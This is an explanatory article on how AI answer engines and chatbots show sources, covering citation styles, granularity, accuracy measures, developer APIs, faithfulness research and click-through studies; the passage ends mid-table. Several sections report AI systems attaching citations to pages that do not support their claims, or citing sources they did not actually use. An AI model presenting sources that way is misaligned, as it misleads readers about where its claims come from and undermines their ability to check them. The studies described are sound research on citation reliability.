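# How AI Answers Show Their Sources: In-line Citations, Reference Lists, Highlighting and Quotation, and Whether Users Can Trace Claims

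## What are the ways of showing a source, and what does each let a reader trace?

An AI answer cites its sources by showing, next to its text, the documents or web pages that should support it. Answer engines such as Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot respond to web searches with a written answer that contains citations, while older search engines return a ranked list of links. Chatbots that read a user's own files and research tools that answer questions from scientific papers also cite sources. Language models can write fluent statements that are false, and citations give readers a place to start checking.

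Some AI systems put a numbered citation after a sentence, others list their sources at the end of the answer, and a few highlight or quote the relevant words. The choice strongly affects how much work a reader must do to trace a claim.

A claim is a single statement in an answer that someone could check and find true or false. The evidence span is the exact words in a source that support or contradict the claim. Traceability is how easily a reader can get from the claim to the evidence span, and verification is reading the evidence and judging whether it supports the claim.

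### The steps of checking a claim

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) gives an example in which someone asks for the diameter of Jupiter's largest moon. The model answers that the moon, Ganymede, has a diameter of 5,268 km, and it attaches two sources. One is NASA's *Ganymede Facts*, which includes the words "Jupiter's moon Ganymede is the largest moon in our solar system". The other is Cool Cosmos' *What is the largest moon in the Solar System?*, a four-sentence page on a Caltech website, which includes the words "Ganymede has a diameter of 3270 miles (5,268 km)".

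To check the figure, a reader has to notice that it has a source, identify that source, find the passage, and judge whether it supports the claim. Finding the passage takes seconds on the Cool Cosmos page. The NASA page is much longer, with sections on the moon's discovery, orbit, magnetic field and appearances in science fiction, and the diameter is well down the page.

*SemanticCite* (2025) describes how academic readers trace a citation to a whole paper: they stop reading, find the source, search a long document for the relevant part, and then return to the original text. In *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025) give rough estimates of the effort each step takes. They use information foraging theory, which models people looking for information as animals looking for food and calls any hint of what lies behind a link "scent". Looking at a citation number takes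 almost no effort, but the number has very little scent because it rarely conveys what evidence the source contains. Reviewing the source is the only step they rate as taking more than low effort. If the cited page only repeats another work, the reader has found what they call second-degree evidence and has another document to look up.

### Six display styles

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on language models that generate text with references to evidence. It contains the broadest catalogue of ways of showing a source, divided into six styles. The table applies each style to the Ganymede answer.

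| Style | What the reader sees | The Ganymede answer in this style |
|---|---|---|
| In-line citation | A number, link or badge directly after the claim | The sentence ends with two small linked numbers, one for each page |
| Citation report | A separate list of sources, not tied to individual claims | The sentence has no marker; both pages appear in a list underneath |
| Passage | Retrieved source text beside the answer, with no markers | A box next to the answer holds a paragraph from each page |
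| Narrative citation | The source's name as part of the sentence | "According to Cool Cosmos, Ganymede is 5,268 km across" |
| Highlight gradient | Colour on the source words behind a claim, and often on the claim too | "5,268 km" has the same colour in the answer and on the Cool Cosmos page |
| Quotation | Source text word for word inside the answer, marked as such | Ganymede has "a diameter of 3270 miles (5,268 km)" |

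In-line citations show the reader that a particular sentence has a source and let them open it with one click. A citation report shows sources only for the answer as a whole, so the reader has to work out which source goes with which claim. That is easy for one sentence and two pages, but for a long answer with twenty sources it could mean opening most of them. Schreieder and colleagues therefore call citation reports less transparent.

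The passage style shows the source's words, so readers don't have to look them up, but it doesn't connect specific lines of the passage to specific claims. Schreieder and colleagues think this style is better suited to testing citation methods than to ordinary readers.

Narrative citations name the source within the claim, which reads naturally and helps someone who wants to know at once whether a figure comes from NASA or from a forum. But a name without a link gives the reader nothing to open, and some names are too vague to identify a source. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that attributes an application deadline to an agency's "official notice" without showing the notice. Biswas and Lin searched for such attributions in logs of conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. Among 368,644 answers to which the user made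 a relevant reply, 31.9% invoked research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, and 1.33% contained a written web address. The first figure is not a count of narrative citations in the survey's sense, because the word patterns used in the search match phrases like "experts recommend" as well as properly named sources. Some logs may also have lost links that users saw at the time. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many answers sound sourced but give the reader nothing to open.

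Highlight gradients and quotations let a reader trace a claim to the evidence span. Highlighting shows the reader where to look in the source, while a quotation puts the span in the answer itself. Worledge and colleagues explain that quoting the source exactly also shortens the last step, because the reader only has to check that the answer has not taken the words out of context. With reworded text, the reader must also decide whether the rewording is faithful. Quotation marks alone do not identify the source, so the answer also needs a link or a name.

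In all six, the reader still has to judge whether the cited text supports the statement. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) makes this point about two commercial products, ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM, which both link markers in the text to a panel of source material.

Those two products each combine in-line markers with something close to a citation report, so the styles are not exclusive. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, built four interfaces of this kind. All four gave the same details about each source (title, website and a text snippet) but put them in different places: in a list that opens on a click, in a hover card (a small preview that appears when the pointer rests on a citation), in a list always visible under the answer, or in a sidebar lined up with the markers. The designs differ in whether the details are visible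 without a click or hover, and in how close they are to the marker in the text. The six-style scheme includes neither property, so two systems with "in-line citations" may feel quite different to use.

### How common each style is

In-line citations are the most common method in the research. Schreieder and colleagues found them in 62% of the 134 papers, and the number of papers using them rose from 11 in 2023 to 67 in 2024. Citation reports grew more slowly, from 10 papers to 19. Highlight gradients first appeared in 2024 and remain rare. Only one paper used quotation to show evidence to the reader, though 13% of the papers work with quotes in some form, for instance by training or prompting a model to pick out supporting quotes before it writes.

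These figures cover only research papers found in a February 2025 search. The search combined "citation", "attribution" or "quote" with terms for language models, and most of the results came from computational linguistics and preprint collections. Only seven of the 134 papers came from the ACM Digital Library, where much of the work on interface design appears. The survey is therefore a good guide to what citation methods are built to output, but a weaker one to what designers have tried on screen. The classification looks reasonably dependable. Two authors classified 30 papers independently, and their agreement score for citation style was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement.

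### How finely a citation points

Citations differ in how much of a source they point to, as well as in style. An in-line number can lead to a whole book, a chapter, or one sentence, and it looks the same on the page in every case. In 2024, Worledge and colleagues chose Google's Gemini as the commercial system to test because it directed users to specific sentences within sources, while Perplexity, SearchGPT and YouChat cited entire sources.

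Most research systems cite a whole document or a paragraph. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 43% of papers have systems that cite by the document and 40% by the paragraph, which usually means whatever chunk of text the system retrieved. Only 12% cite by the sentence and 2% by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. The number of papers on sentence-level citation rose from two in 2023 to twelve in 2024. Some interfaces cite by the phrase. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) describes one, Traceable Texts, as linking phrases in an AI-written summary to the corresponding phrases in the source.

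Schreieder and colleagues write that in-line citations allow readers to verify individual claims. These citations do connect a source to an individual claim, but whether a reader can verify the claim in reasonable time depends on how much text the citation points to.

In the Ganymede example, the granularity of the citation could change whether a reader thinks the source supports the answer. If the first marker leads to the whole NASA page, a reader who searches it for "5,268" finds nothing. Under a heading about size and distance, the page gives the diameter as about 3,270 miles, or 5,260 kilometres. Cool Cosmos also gives 3,270 miles but puts it at 5,268 km. (The conversion comes to about 5,263 km, so the mismatch is probably rounding.) A careful reader might conclude that the NASA page contradicts the answer. If the marker leads instead to the one sentence that Worledge and colleagues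 cite, the reader does not see the mismatch, because that sentence gives no diameter. It supports the other half of the answer, that Ganymede is Jupiter's largest moon.

Citations also vary in how much of the answer they cover. The Ganymede sentence makes two claims, one about rank and one about size, and two markers at its end do not show which source supports which claim. Kambhamettu and colleagues address this by splitting a cited sentence into its claims when the reader clicks on it and listing the evidence for each.

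### Citation precision and citation coverage

Citations can be wrong, and researchers commonly score them on two measures. Worledge and colleagues define citation precision as the share of citations whose source supports at least one claim in the sentence they accompany. They define citation coverage as the share of sentences whose claims are all supported by the sources cited with them. Both measures draw on an earlier study, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), which called the second one citation recall. Annotators count a source as supporting a claim if they could truthfully say "according to this source" and then state the claim.

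The Ganymede sentence scores perfectly on both precision and coverage. Each source supports at least one claim, so precision is 2 out of 2, and together they support the whole sentence, so coverage is 1 out of 1. If the Cool Cosmos citation were removed, precision would still be perfect, at 1 out of 1, because the remaining sentence from NASA supports the claim about rank. Coverage would drop to zero, because nothing would support the diameter. If the model had instead kept both citations and added a third to an irrelevant page about Mercury, precision would fall to 2 out of 3 and coverage would not change. A system can therefore score well on precision by citing sources only for the easy parts of what it writes. Coverage is more useful to a reader who wants to know whether a whole sentence is safe to repeat.

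Coverage is all or nothing for each sentence, so a long sentence with one unsupported detail scores the same as a sentence with no support. Annotators also decide for themselves how to divide a sentence into separate claims. Neither measure tests whether the claims are true. If both web pages had the diameter wrong, the sentence would keep its perfect scores. Worledge and colleagues assume that their sources are reliable. They also measure effort as time to verify, which is how long a person takes to decide whether the cited sources support a sentence.

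### Trust, preference, checking and judgement

Precision and coverage describe the answer, while studies of how a display affects its reader measure at least four other outcomes, which are easy to confuse. Suppose the model swaps two digits and writes that Ganymede is 5,628 km across, with the same two sources attached. Trust is how reliable the reader thinks the answer or the system is. Preference is whether the reader would choose this answer over another. Checking behaviour is what the reader does about the sources, such as hovering over a marker, opening a page or asking where a number came from. Accuracy of judgement is whether the reader rejects 5,628. Someone could trust the answer, prefer it to one without sources, click through to Cool Cosmos, see 5,268 there, and still miss the swap.

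*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, similarly distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's correct claims and rejecting its incorrect ones. The review notes that a person who accepts everything an accurate system suggests will get good results, but is merely complying, not relying on it appropriately.

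People who trust an AI system more may check its evidence less. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, trust in the system had a modest negative correlation (−0.29) with use of the underlying evidence. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". However, lower trust does not reliably change what people do. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), a detailed display of claims and evidence lowered 26 researchers' trust in the model but not their reliance on the text it had written. Users can also be satisfied without checking. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), users seldom hovered over or clicked on references but were mostly happy with the answers.

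Studies disagree on whether people prefer answers with more citations. In *Search Arena* (2025), a study of votes between answers from models with web search, people favoured answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones (0.29). In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied 102 researchers comparing answers to scientific questions. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8. In a second, much smaller set of comparisons, expert judges also marked down answers whose in-line numbers did not match the reference list. The two studies may disagree partly because their voters differed, and partly because Hou and colleagues estimate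 the effect of citation count with variety held fixed, which leaves mostly repeat citations of the same few works. Neither result shows whether the voters could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Records of behaviour also have limits. Biswas and Lin classed a user's next message as checking if it asked for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?". This measure counts attempts to check, whether or not they succeeded. Their logs also don't include clicks on sources, so a user who opened a source, was satisfied and asked nothing more can't be distinguished from one who never checked.

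Accuracy of judgement is the hardest of these to measure, partly because it covers both whether the source supports the claim and whether the claim is true. The annotators for Worledge and colleagues judged the first, while fact-checking experiments usually test the second. A reader can get the first right and the second wrong when the source is mistaken. An experiment on either question also needs some bad answers, because if every claim is correct and every citation sound, a participant who accepts everything without looking gets a perfect score.

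## How does a system attach a source to a claim, and what does the citation guarantee?

A language model writes an answer one token at a time and keeps no record of where each statement came from. Some statements come from documents in the model's prompt, some from what it learned in training, and some from both. To show sources, developers have to add a step that connects claims to documents. The design of that step determines which errors can occur and what a citation guarantees.

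Most answer engines search for documents, then have a model write from the results, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Search Engines in the AI Era* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. The system retrieves documents that probably contain the answer, puts them into a prompt with the user's question, and instructs the model to write an answer with citations. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a similar process for its web search tool, in which each result has a title, a web address and a text snippet, and the model can search again if the first results aren't enough.

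A system can choose the evidence for a claim before the model writes, while it writes, or after it finishes. All three methods can produce the same small number after a sentence, so readers can't tell from the screen which one a product uses.

### Choosing evidence during, after or before writing

The model can choose evidence as it writes if the software numbers the passages in the prompt and instructs the model to put the right number after each claim. In the Ganymede example, if the NASA passage is number 1 and the Cool Cosmos passage is number 2, the model would write a marker containing a 2 after "5,268 km", and the software would turn the marker into a link. This takes only one pass, so it is quick and uses little compute. But the model predicts the marker the same way it predicts every other word, so it might write the wrong number, leave the marker out, or put a marker after something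 it learned in training. Software can easily detect a number that matches no passage, but it can't easily detect a number that points to the wrong passage.

An interface that relies on these markers can show that a passage was in the prompt and that the model cited it, but not that the passage supports the claim. A link to the whole page may also mislead readers about what the model was given, because the prompt may have contained only a snippet.

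A post-hoc system looks for sources after the model has written its answer. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) built one to compare with their own method in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*. It split the answer and the documents into sentences, then used a keyword-ranking formula and a small model that compares meanings to find evidence for the answer. Post-hoc citation works on any text, even an answer the model wrote entirely from memory. The cited words always appear in a document, because the software copies them from it.

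Post-hoc matching can fail because the sentence most similar to a claim may not support it. If the model had written that Ganymede is 5,628 km across, a search for similar text would probably still find the Cool Cosmos sentence, which contradicts it. A further check for contradictions could catch this but would take more computation. An interface can truthfully present the match as a related source, or as a supporting one if the check is reliable, but not as the place the answer came from.

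An evidence-first system selects useful source sentences before it writes an answer. It might select "Ganymede has a diameter of 3270 miles (5,268 km)", ask the model to write a sentence from those words alone, and attach their location, which the software already knows, to that sentence. The interface can then show the exact words that were in the model's prompt when it wrote the claim.

Errors can still occur at both stages. The selection step may miss the best sentence, or take one without the qualification that follows it. The writing step may distort the evidence or add to it from memory. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues note that researchers have had limited success making models write only from the documents they receive. So even here, the display shows what evidence was available, but the reader has to trust that the model used it.

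### What developer tools return

Many products use another company's model through an application programming interface (API). The data the API returns with each citation limits which display styles a product can easily offer.

OpenAI's guide *Web search* describes a web citation as a page address, a page title, and start and end positions counted in characters of the answer. In the guide's sample response, a citation covers characters 2606 to 2758 of the answer but doesn't identify the part of the page that supports that text. A product can use the citation to place a link, build a list of sources or show a title in a hover card. To highlight the evidence, it would have to fetch the page and search for the right passage, which amounts to post-hoc matching. OpenAI also requires products that display web results to show in-line citations as prominent, clickable links, so a product can't offer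 only a separate list.

For citations to files, OpenAI returns a file ID, a file name and the point in the answer where the citation belongs.

The tool described in Anthropic's *Citations* returns the cited text itself. It first divides the documents a developer supplies into sentences, which are the smallest units it can cite by default. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes each citation in a compact internal format, and software converts that into the source's words and their location. This should prevent misquotation, but Claude can still choose a sentence that doesn't support the claim.

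| Tool | What a citation contains | What a product can show directly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, web pages | Page address, title, position in the answer | In-line links, a source list, hover cards with titles |
| OpenAI, files | File ID, file name, position in the answer | In-line markers, a list of files |
| Anthropic, plain text | Exact source text, character positions in the source | In-line markers, quotations, highlighted passages |
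| Anthropic, PDFs | Exact source text, page numbers | In-line markers, quotations, links to a page |

Developers who want finer or coarser citations from Anthropic's tool can divide a document into blocks themselves, and the tool then cites by block. It can't cite images or any scanned page without extractable text, and it doesn't guarantee a citation for every claim. Anthropic warns developers extracting data from documents that a prompt asking only for JSON, a structured data format, may produce few or no citations.

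### How well models cite exact words

A tool that can return exact passages is only useful if the model picks the right ones. Yeginbergen and colleagues tested this with FullCite, a system that makes a model follow every claim with a document's ID and a word-for-word evidence span. They compared three ways of enforcing the format:

- A prompt tells the model what to do, with no further control.
- Constrained decoding restricts which token the model can write next. Once it begins a quotation, only tokens that continue the document's text are available.
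- A repair step lets the model write freely, then replaces an inexact quotation with the closest passage in the cited document, provided that the two share enough words.

The repair step that Yeginbergen and colleagues call "posthoc" corrects a citation the model has already made, rather than searching for a source for an uncited claim.

The experiments used two small open-weight models and three sets of questions: ASQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and ExpertQA (32 specialist fields). The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of the model's choices that were right with the share of all the right choices that it found. The first number in each pair is for documents and the second is for evidence spans. The FullCite rows are for Qwen3-8B, while the post-hoc system worked on answers from the other model, Gemma-3-12B.

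| Method | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullCite, prompt only | 33.9 / 12.8 | 58.1 / 6.2 | 56.4 / 5.6 |
| FullCite, constrained | 74.6 / 55.1 | 43.4 / 17.4 | 65.8 / 27.2 |
| FullCite, repaired | 81.0 / 61.9 | 49.3 / 24.2 | 53.9 / 28.4 |
| Post-hoc matching | 93.7 / 75.1 | 47.4 / 16.8 | 82.5 / 32.7 |

Finding the right span was harder than finding the right document in every case. Controlling the format greatly improved Qwen3-8B's choice of spans but worsened its choice of documents on BioASQ. Simple post-hoc matching did best on ASQA, perhaps because those questions came with fewer than two documents on average, leaving little room for a wrong choice. It lost that advantage on BioASQ, which had five documents per question. ReClaim, an earlier system that uses specially trained models, had the best span score on BioASQ, at 44.0.

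The span scores probably understate how many citations were useful, because a model loses marks for citing a different sentence from the expected one, even if that sentence supports the claim equally well. When Yeginbergen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the citations directly, it rated them highly for support.

The test was also easier than real use because the researchers removed about 350 ASQA questions and 500 ExpertQA questions whose documents contained no explicit evidence. Real search results often include pages that only give background. Under strict enforcement, the model failed to produce a valid citation on ASQA about 40% of the time, even after repeated attempts, and returned a message that it couldn't answer.

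A document's position in the prompt also affected how often it was cited. On BioASQ, 81.8% of citations went to the first two of the five documents. A source may therefore be cited simply because it came early in the list, even if a reader assumes it was the best of those retrieved. Larger models, which Yeginbergen and colleagues didn't test, may do better on all of these measures.

### Whether the cited source produced the claim

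A model can cite exactly the right sentence without having used it to write the claim. Ganymede's diameter is well known, so a model could have learned it in training, written the figure from memory, and then cited Cool Cosmos because the page was in the prompt and gave the same figure. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, call such a citation correct, because the source supports the claim, but unfaithful, because the model did not use the source to produce it.

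Whether the model relied on the page or on memory hardly matters to a reader who opens the page and finds the figure. It matters more to someone who doesn't check and assumes from the citation that the answer is based on the source. It also matters when sources change. If Cool Cosmos corrected its figure, a model that relied on the page would give the new number, while a model that relied on memory might give the old one with the same citation.

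Readers can't settle the question from the text of an answer, because a model can write identical words either way. van Dort and Heuss therefore examined the internal calculations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They gave it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and ran each one twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an unrelated fact of the same form. They told the model to cite the document only if the information came from it.

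They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how the model's preference for citing changed. Their measure of preference was the difference between the model's score for a token that opens a citation and its score for a full stop. They put the effect of each patch on a common scale:

Effect = (patched preference − preference with the irrelevant document) ÷ (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)

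An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the preference for citing.

Citing depended on many parts of the model. Early layers matched the name "Uganda" in the document with "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but changing the model's internal values at that word in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. Many components in the middle layers then added to the signal, and later layers turned it into a decision about whether to cite. Disrupting one middle component removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but no component could produce a citation alone.

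The internal values at the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences on the decision to cite, as they should have been if the model cited the document because it had used it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on shortcuts such as matching names, and that it can decide to cite separately from working out the answer. It could therefore cite the document for an answer that isn't grounded in it.

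The results of their interventions fit this explanation. Strengthening the components by a factor of 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were right. Weakening them removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents.

The study has important limits. It covers one fairly small model, and the main experiments used a single short document. Because van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produced its answers, they only infer that answering and citing are separate, and they don't measure how often a citation is unfaithful. The irrelevant documents were random facts, so a missing name was usually enough to identify them as irrelevant. A harder test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital.

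They tried the same adjustment on 6,808 questions that each came with several documents. It raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%, a large relative gain but still a very low rate. Other researchers compute how strongly each source token influenced an answer, which tests faithfulness more directly.

### How often citations fail

The best-known figures on citation accuracy are now mainly of historical interest. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu et al., 2023) found that, across four answer engines, 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations. When Narayanan Venkit and colleagues later had 21 experts try YouChat, Bing Copilot or Perplexity, all 21 complained that the engine had misattributed or misinterpreted sources.

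The largest recent audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), covers the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. They used a language model to split these into 98,020 checkable claims and to compare each claim with the text of the cited pages.

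The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. Of all the claims, 7.0% were not mentioned on any cited page, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, and 1.4% were ones on which the cited pages disagreed with each other. For example, one overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, while a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. In 41.9% of the overviews, the cited pages supported every claim.

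The true failure rate could be lower. The researchers didn't collect social media pages or videos, so some claims that looked unsupported may have come from there. If all the doubtful cases came from those sources, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also caused false alarms, because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them. The checking model seems reliable, because human annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they reviewed. In the other two cases, the model had overstated the support for the claim.

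The 11.0% figure may also understate how often a reader who clicks on a claim's citation would fail to find support for it. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every page the overview cited, so a claim passed even if its own citation led to the wrong page, as long as another cited page supported it.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found a much higher failure rate in AI Overviews on health. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. A classifier found that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements it could check. Human coders were more lenient, so the researchers adjusted the figure to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, though no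 cited page gave that advice.

Of the 24,060 statements in the overviews, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation. Overviews with no citations at all were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

The gap between the two audits is hard to explain fully. The difficulty of health as a subject isn't enough to explain it, because Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims, though they had only 74 health overviews. Agnoli and colleagues point out that their own questions were more complex and that the two teams used different checking models. Question length alone is probably not the reason, since Agnoli and colleagues' main conclusions held when they repeated the analysis on shorter questions. Xu and colleagues also checked claims against all cited pages, which may have raised their support rate. The 11% figure is best read as an estimate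 for popular searches under a lenient test, and the health figure as a warning that answers to harder questions may be less well supported.

Agnoli and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.01) between how well an overview's sources supported it and its score on the physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness. Overviews without citations scored about the same (40.4% of the available points) as those with them (39.2%). The sources may have been outdated, the model may have relied mostly on its training, or the system may have added citations after writing the overview. The data don't show which explanation is correct, but the last two would produce the kind of unfaithful citation that van Dort and Heuss describe.

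A study of chatbots answering news questions found a similarly weak link between citing sources and being right. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots for 14 days in February 2026. They wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC reporting in six languages and told the chatbots to cite their sources. GPT-5 cited at least one page in 97.8% of its responses and got 85.0% of the questions right. Gemini 3 Pro cited pages least often, in 84.7% of responses, but got 93.7% right.

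Across the six chatbots, citation rate did not reliably predict accuracy (rank correlation 0.31, p = 0.54). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only six systems a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The citation rate also counted any web address, whether or not the page supported the answer.

Failure to find relevant material caused 38.8% of the errors in that study, and another 32.7% occurred when a chatbot found a different source with different details. One question drew on a BBC Hindi article which reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. A chatbot answered from English-language sources, which put the figure at 10–12%. A citation to one of those sources would support the answer, but the answer would still be wrong for the question.

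### Why the source list is not a record of what the system read

The list of sources under an answer usually leaves out some of what the system used, though readers may take it for a complete bibliography. OpenAI's developer tool, for example, provides citations for only the most relevant pages, and a separate "sources" field that OpenAI describes as the complete list of pages the model consulted. A product that displays only the citations therefore hides pages that the model read but didn't cite, including any that disagreed with the answer. Even the longer list can't include what the model learned in training.

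In *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026) examined responses they captured from four services in July 2026, looking for a record of pages that were read but not cited. They run a company that sells measurements of how often AI services cite a website, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. In 77 responses from Perplexity's API, the "search results" field contained the same pages as the citations. In 179 responses from Gemini's API, the answer credited every source the API returned. Google's AI Overviews provided only one list. None of these three services showed which pages they had read without citing.

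ChatGPT's responses did contain two different lists, but its citations did not come from the longer one. Of 604 pages that ChatGPT cited, only 5 appeared among the 1,481 search results visible to the researchers. The other cited pages must have come from searches that ChatGPT didn't reveal, or from no search at all. The responses were captured through another company's scraping tool and came from the consumer version of ChatGPT, not the developer tool with the "sources" field.

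Some systems may also add sources while they write. Mehri and colleagues quote Google's statement that its models "identify more supporting web pages" as they generate a response. Google also says that AI Overviews may run several related searches for a single question, and outsiders can't see all of them. A page in the final list could have shaped the answer from the start or been added later to support it.

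The list can also change from one request to the next. When Mehri and colleagues sent Google the same query twice on the same day, about two-thirds of the pages cited in one AI Overview appeared in the other. Someone who repeats a search to find a source again may not see it.

Website owners can sometimes learn more from their server logs, which record when an answer engine fetches a page. But some engines answer from stored copies without fetching anything, and a fetch doesn't prove that the model used the page.

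## How often do people open the sources?

Most people who see an AI answer at the top of a search page don't open any of its sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found that when a search page had a Google AI Overview, people clicked a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits. Studies in other settings have found higher rates. Readers can also check a claim without clicking, so the 1% figure doesn't show how often people check answers.

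### Pew's browsing data

Pew used browsing records from 900 US adults on a survey panel who had agreed to let software track the pages they visited. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI Overview.

The records listed each page's address but not its contents, so Pew's researchers had to infer the clicks. In April they had a web-scraping service repeat every search and save the results, including up to three of the sources cited in each Overview. If the next page a person had visited matched one of the saved sources, the researchers counted a click on a cited source.

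People also clicked on ordinary search results less often when an Overview appeared (8% of visits) than when none did (15%), and they ended their browsing session more often (26% compared with 16%). But with or without an Overview, about two-thirds of searches ended with the person going elsewhere on Google or leaving the site without clicking a result. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click through to a website.

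Google rejected Pew's findings. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the company said the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset that is not representative of Search traffic". Google also said it had seen no significant drop in total traffic to websites.

The quoted statement doesn't explain what was wrong with the method, but one weakness is that Pew compared different kinds of search. Overviews appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but only 8% of searches of one or two words. People who ask questions may click on fewer results anyway. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. Their statistical model accounted for each search's length and wording and each person's usual habits. The odds of a click on a search result were still roughly half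 as high when an Overview appeared, although the gap was smaller for longer searches. The model can't account for every difference between searches, such as whether someone wanted a quick fact or a long read.

That weakness affects the comparison between 8% and 15%, but not the 1% figure, which is a simple count. The count depends on how well the April pages matched what people saw in March. If an Overview's sources had changed in between, Pew would have missed some clicks. It would also have missed any click on a fourth or fifth source. But when a page appeared in both the Overview and the ordinary results, Pew credited the click to the Overview. These errors could have moved the figure in either direction, but the true rate would be 10% only if Pew had missed nine out of ten clicks.

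The charge that the set of searches was skewed is weaker. People made these searches in daily life, and the panel recruited its members by sampling home addresses, so the searches are more representative than a list chosen by researchers. The panel leaves out people who refuse tracking and everyone outside the United States. Google's point about total traffic doesn't show how often people open sources, because total traffic could hold steady if people searched more but opened fewer sources per search.

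Some people may not have seen any sources to click. Chapekis and colleagues note that on a phone, an Overview may display no sources until the user taps "Show more".

### Experiments on Google Search

Two experiments in 2026 avoided the problem of comparing different searches by randomly assigning who saw AI answers. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 US desktop Chrome users and had them install an extension for two weeks. The extension left the search page unchanged for one group, while for another it removed every Overview and moved the other results up. More than 95% of participants in these two groups noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure.

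According to PPC Land's report on the June 2026 revision, people who saw an Overview made 0.37 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.62 for people whose extension hid it. The share of these searches with no outside click was 73% with the Overview and 54% without. On searches that didn't trigger an Overview, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the Overview caused the difference.

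The count of outside clicks included clicks on the Overview's own citations. Hiding the Overview removed those links, but people still visited more websites, so the citations replaced only a small part of the traffic lost to the Overview.

In an article about their experiment, Agarwal and Sen estimate that about 8% of all clicks were on citations in Overviews. That is about 3 citation clicks per 100 searches with an Overview if "all clicks" means clicks from those searches only, and closer to 10 if it means clicks from every search. Both rates are higher than Pew's 1%, but the studies aren't directly comparable because Agarwal and Sen recorded clicks instead of inferring them, included only fairly active desktop users, and ran their experiment almost a year later.

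Wang, Gleason and colleagues ran the other experiment, with 1,100 participants, and published it in August 2026 as *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*. According to Lazuk's summary in *Examining New Research* (2026), removing Google's AI features raised the share of searches that led to an outside website by 8.8 percentage points. Restricting people to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, lowered it by 18.8 points. These figures show that AI answers replace visits to websites, but they don't show how often people open citations because they include clicks to any outside website.

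People restricted to AI Mode also reported less trust in the information they found on Google. Some complained of fewer or less varied sources and of trouble reaching particular websites. Agarwal and Sen's third group, which used only AI Mode, also made fewer outside clicks and gave lower satisfaction ratings, but so many people dropped out of the group that its results are only suggestive.

### A newspaper's search tool

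People open cited sources much more often on a newspaper's own website. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment that *The Washington Post* ran with 37,561 readers in October and November 2024. All of them could search the paper's archive, and for 10,922 of them the page also showed an AI answer above the usual results, with links to up to five articles. The table shows what readers did immediately after a search.

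| Next action | Usual results only | AI answer added |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an article cited in an AI answer | 0.0% | 14.3% |
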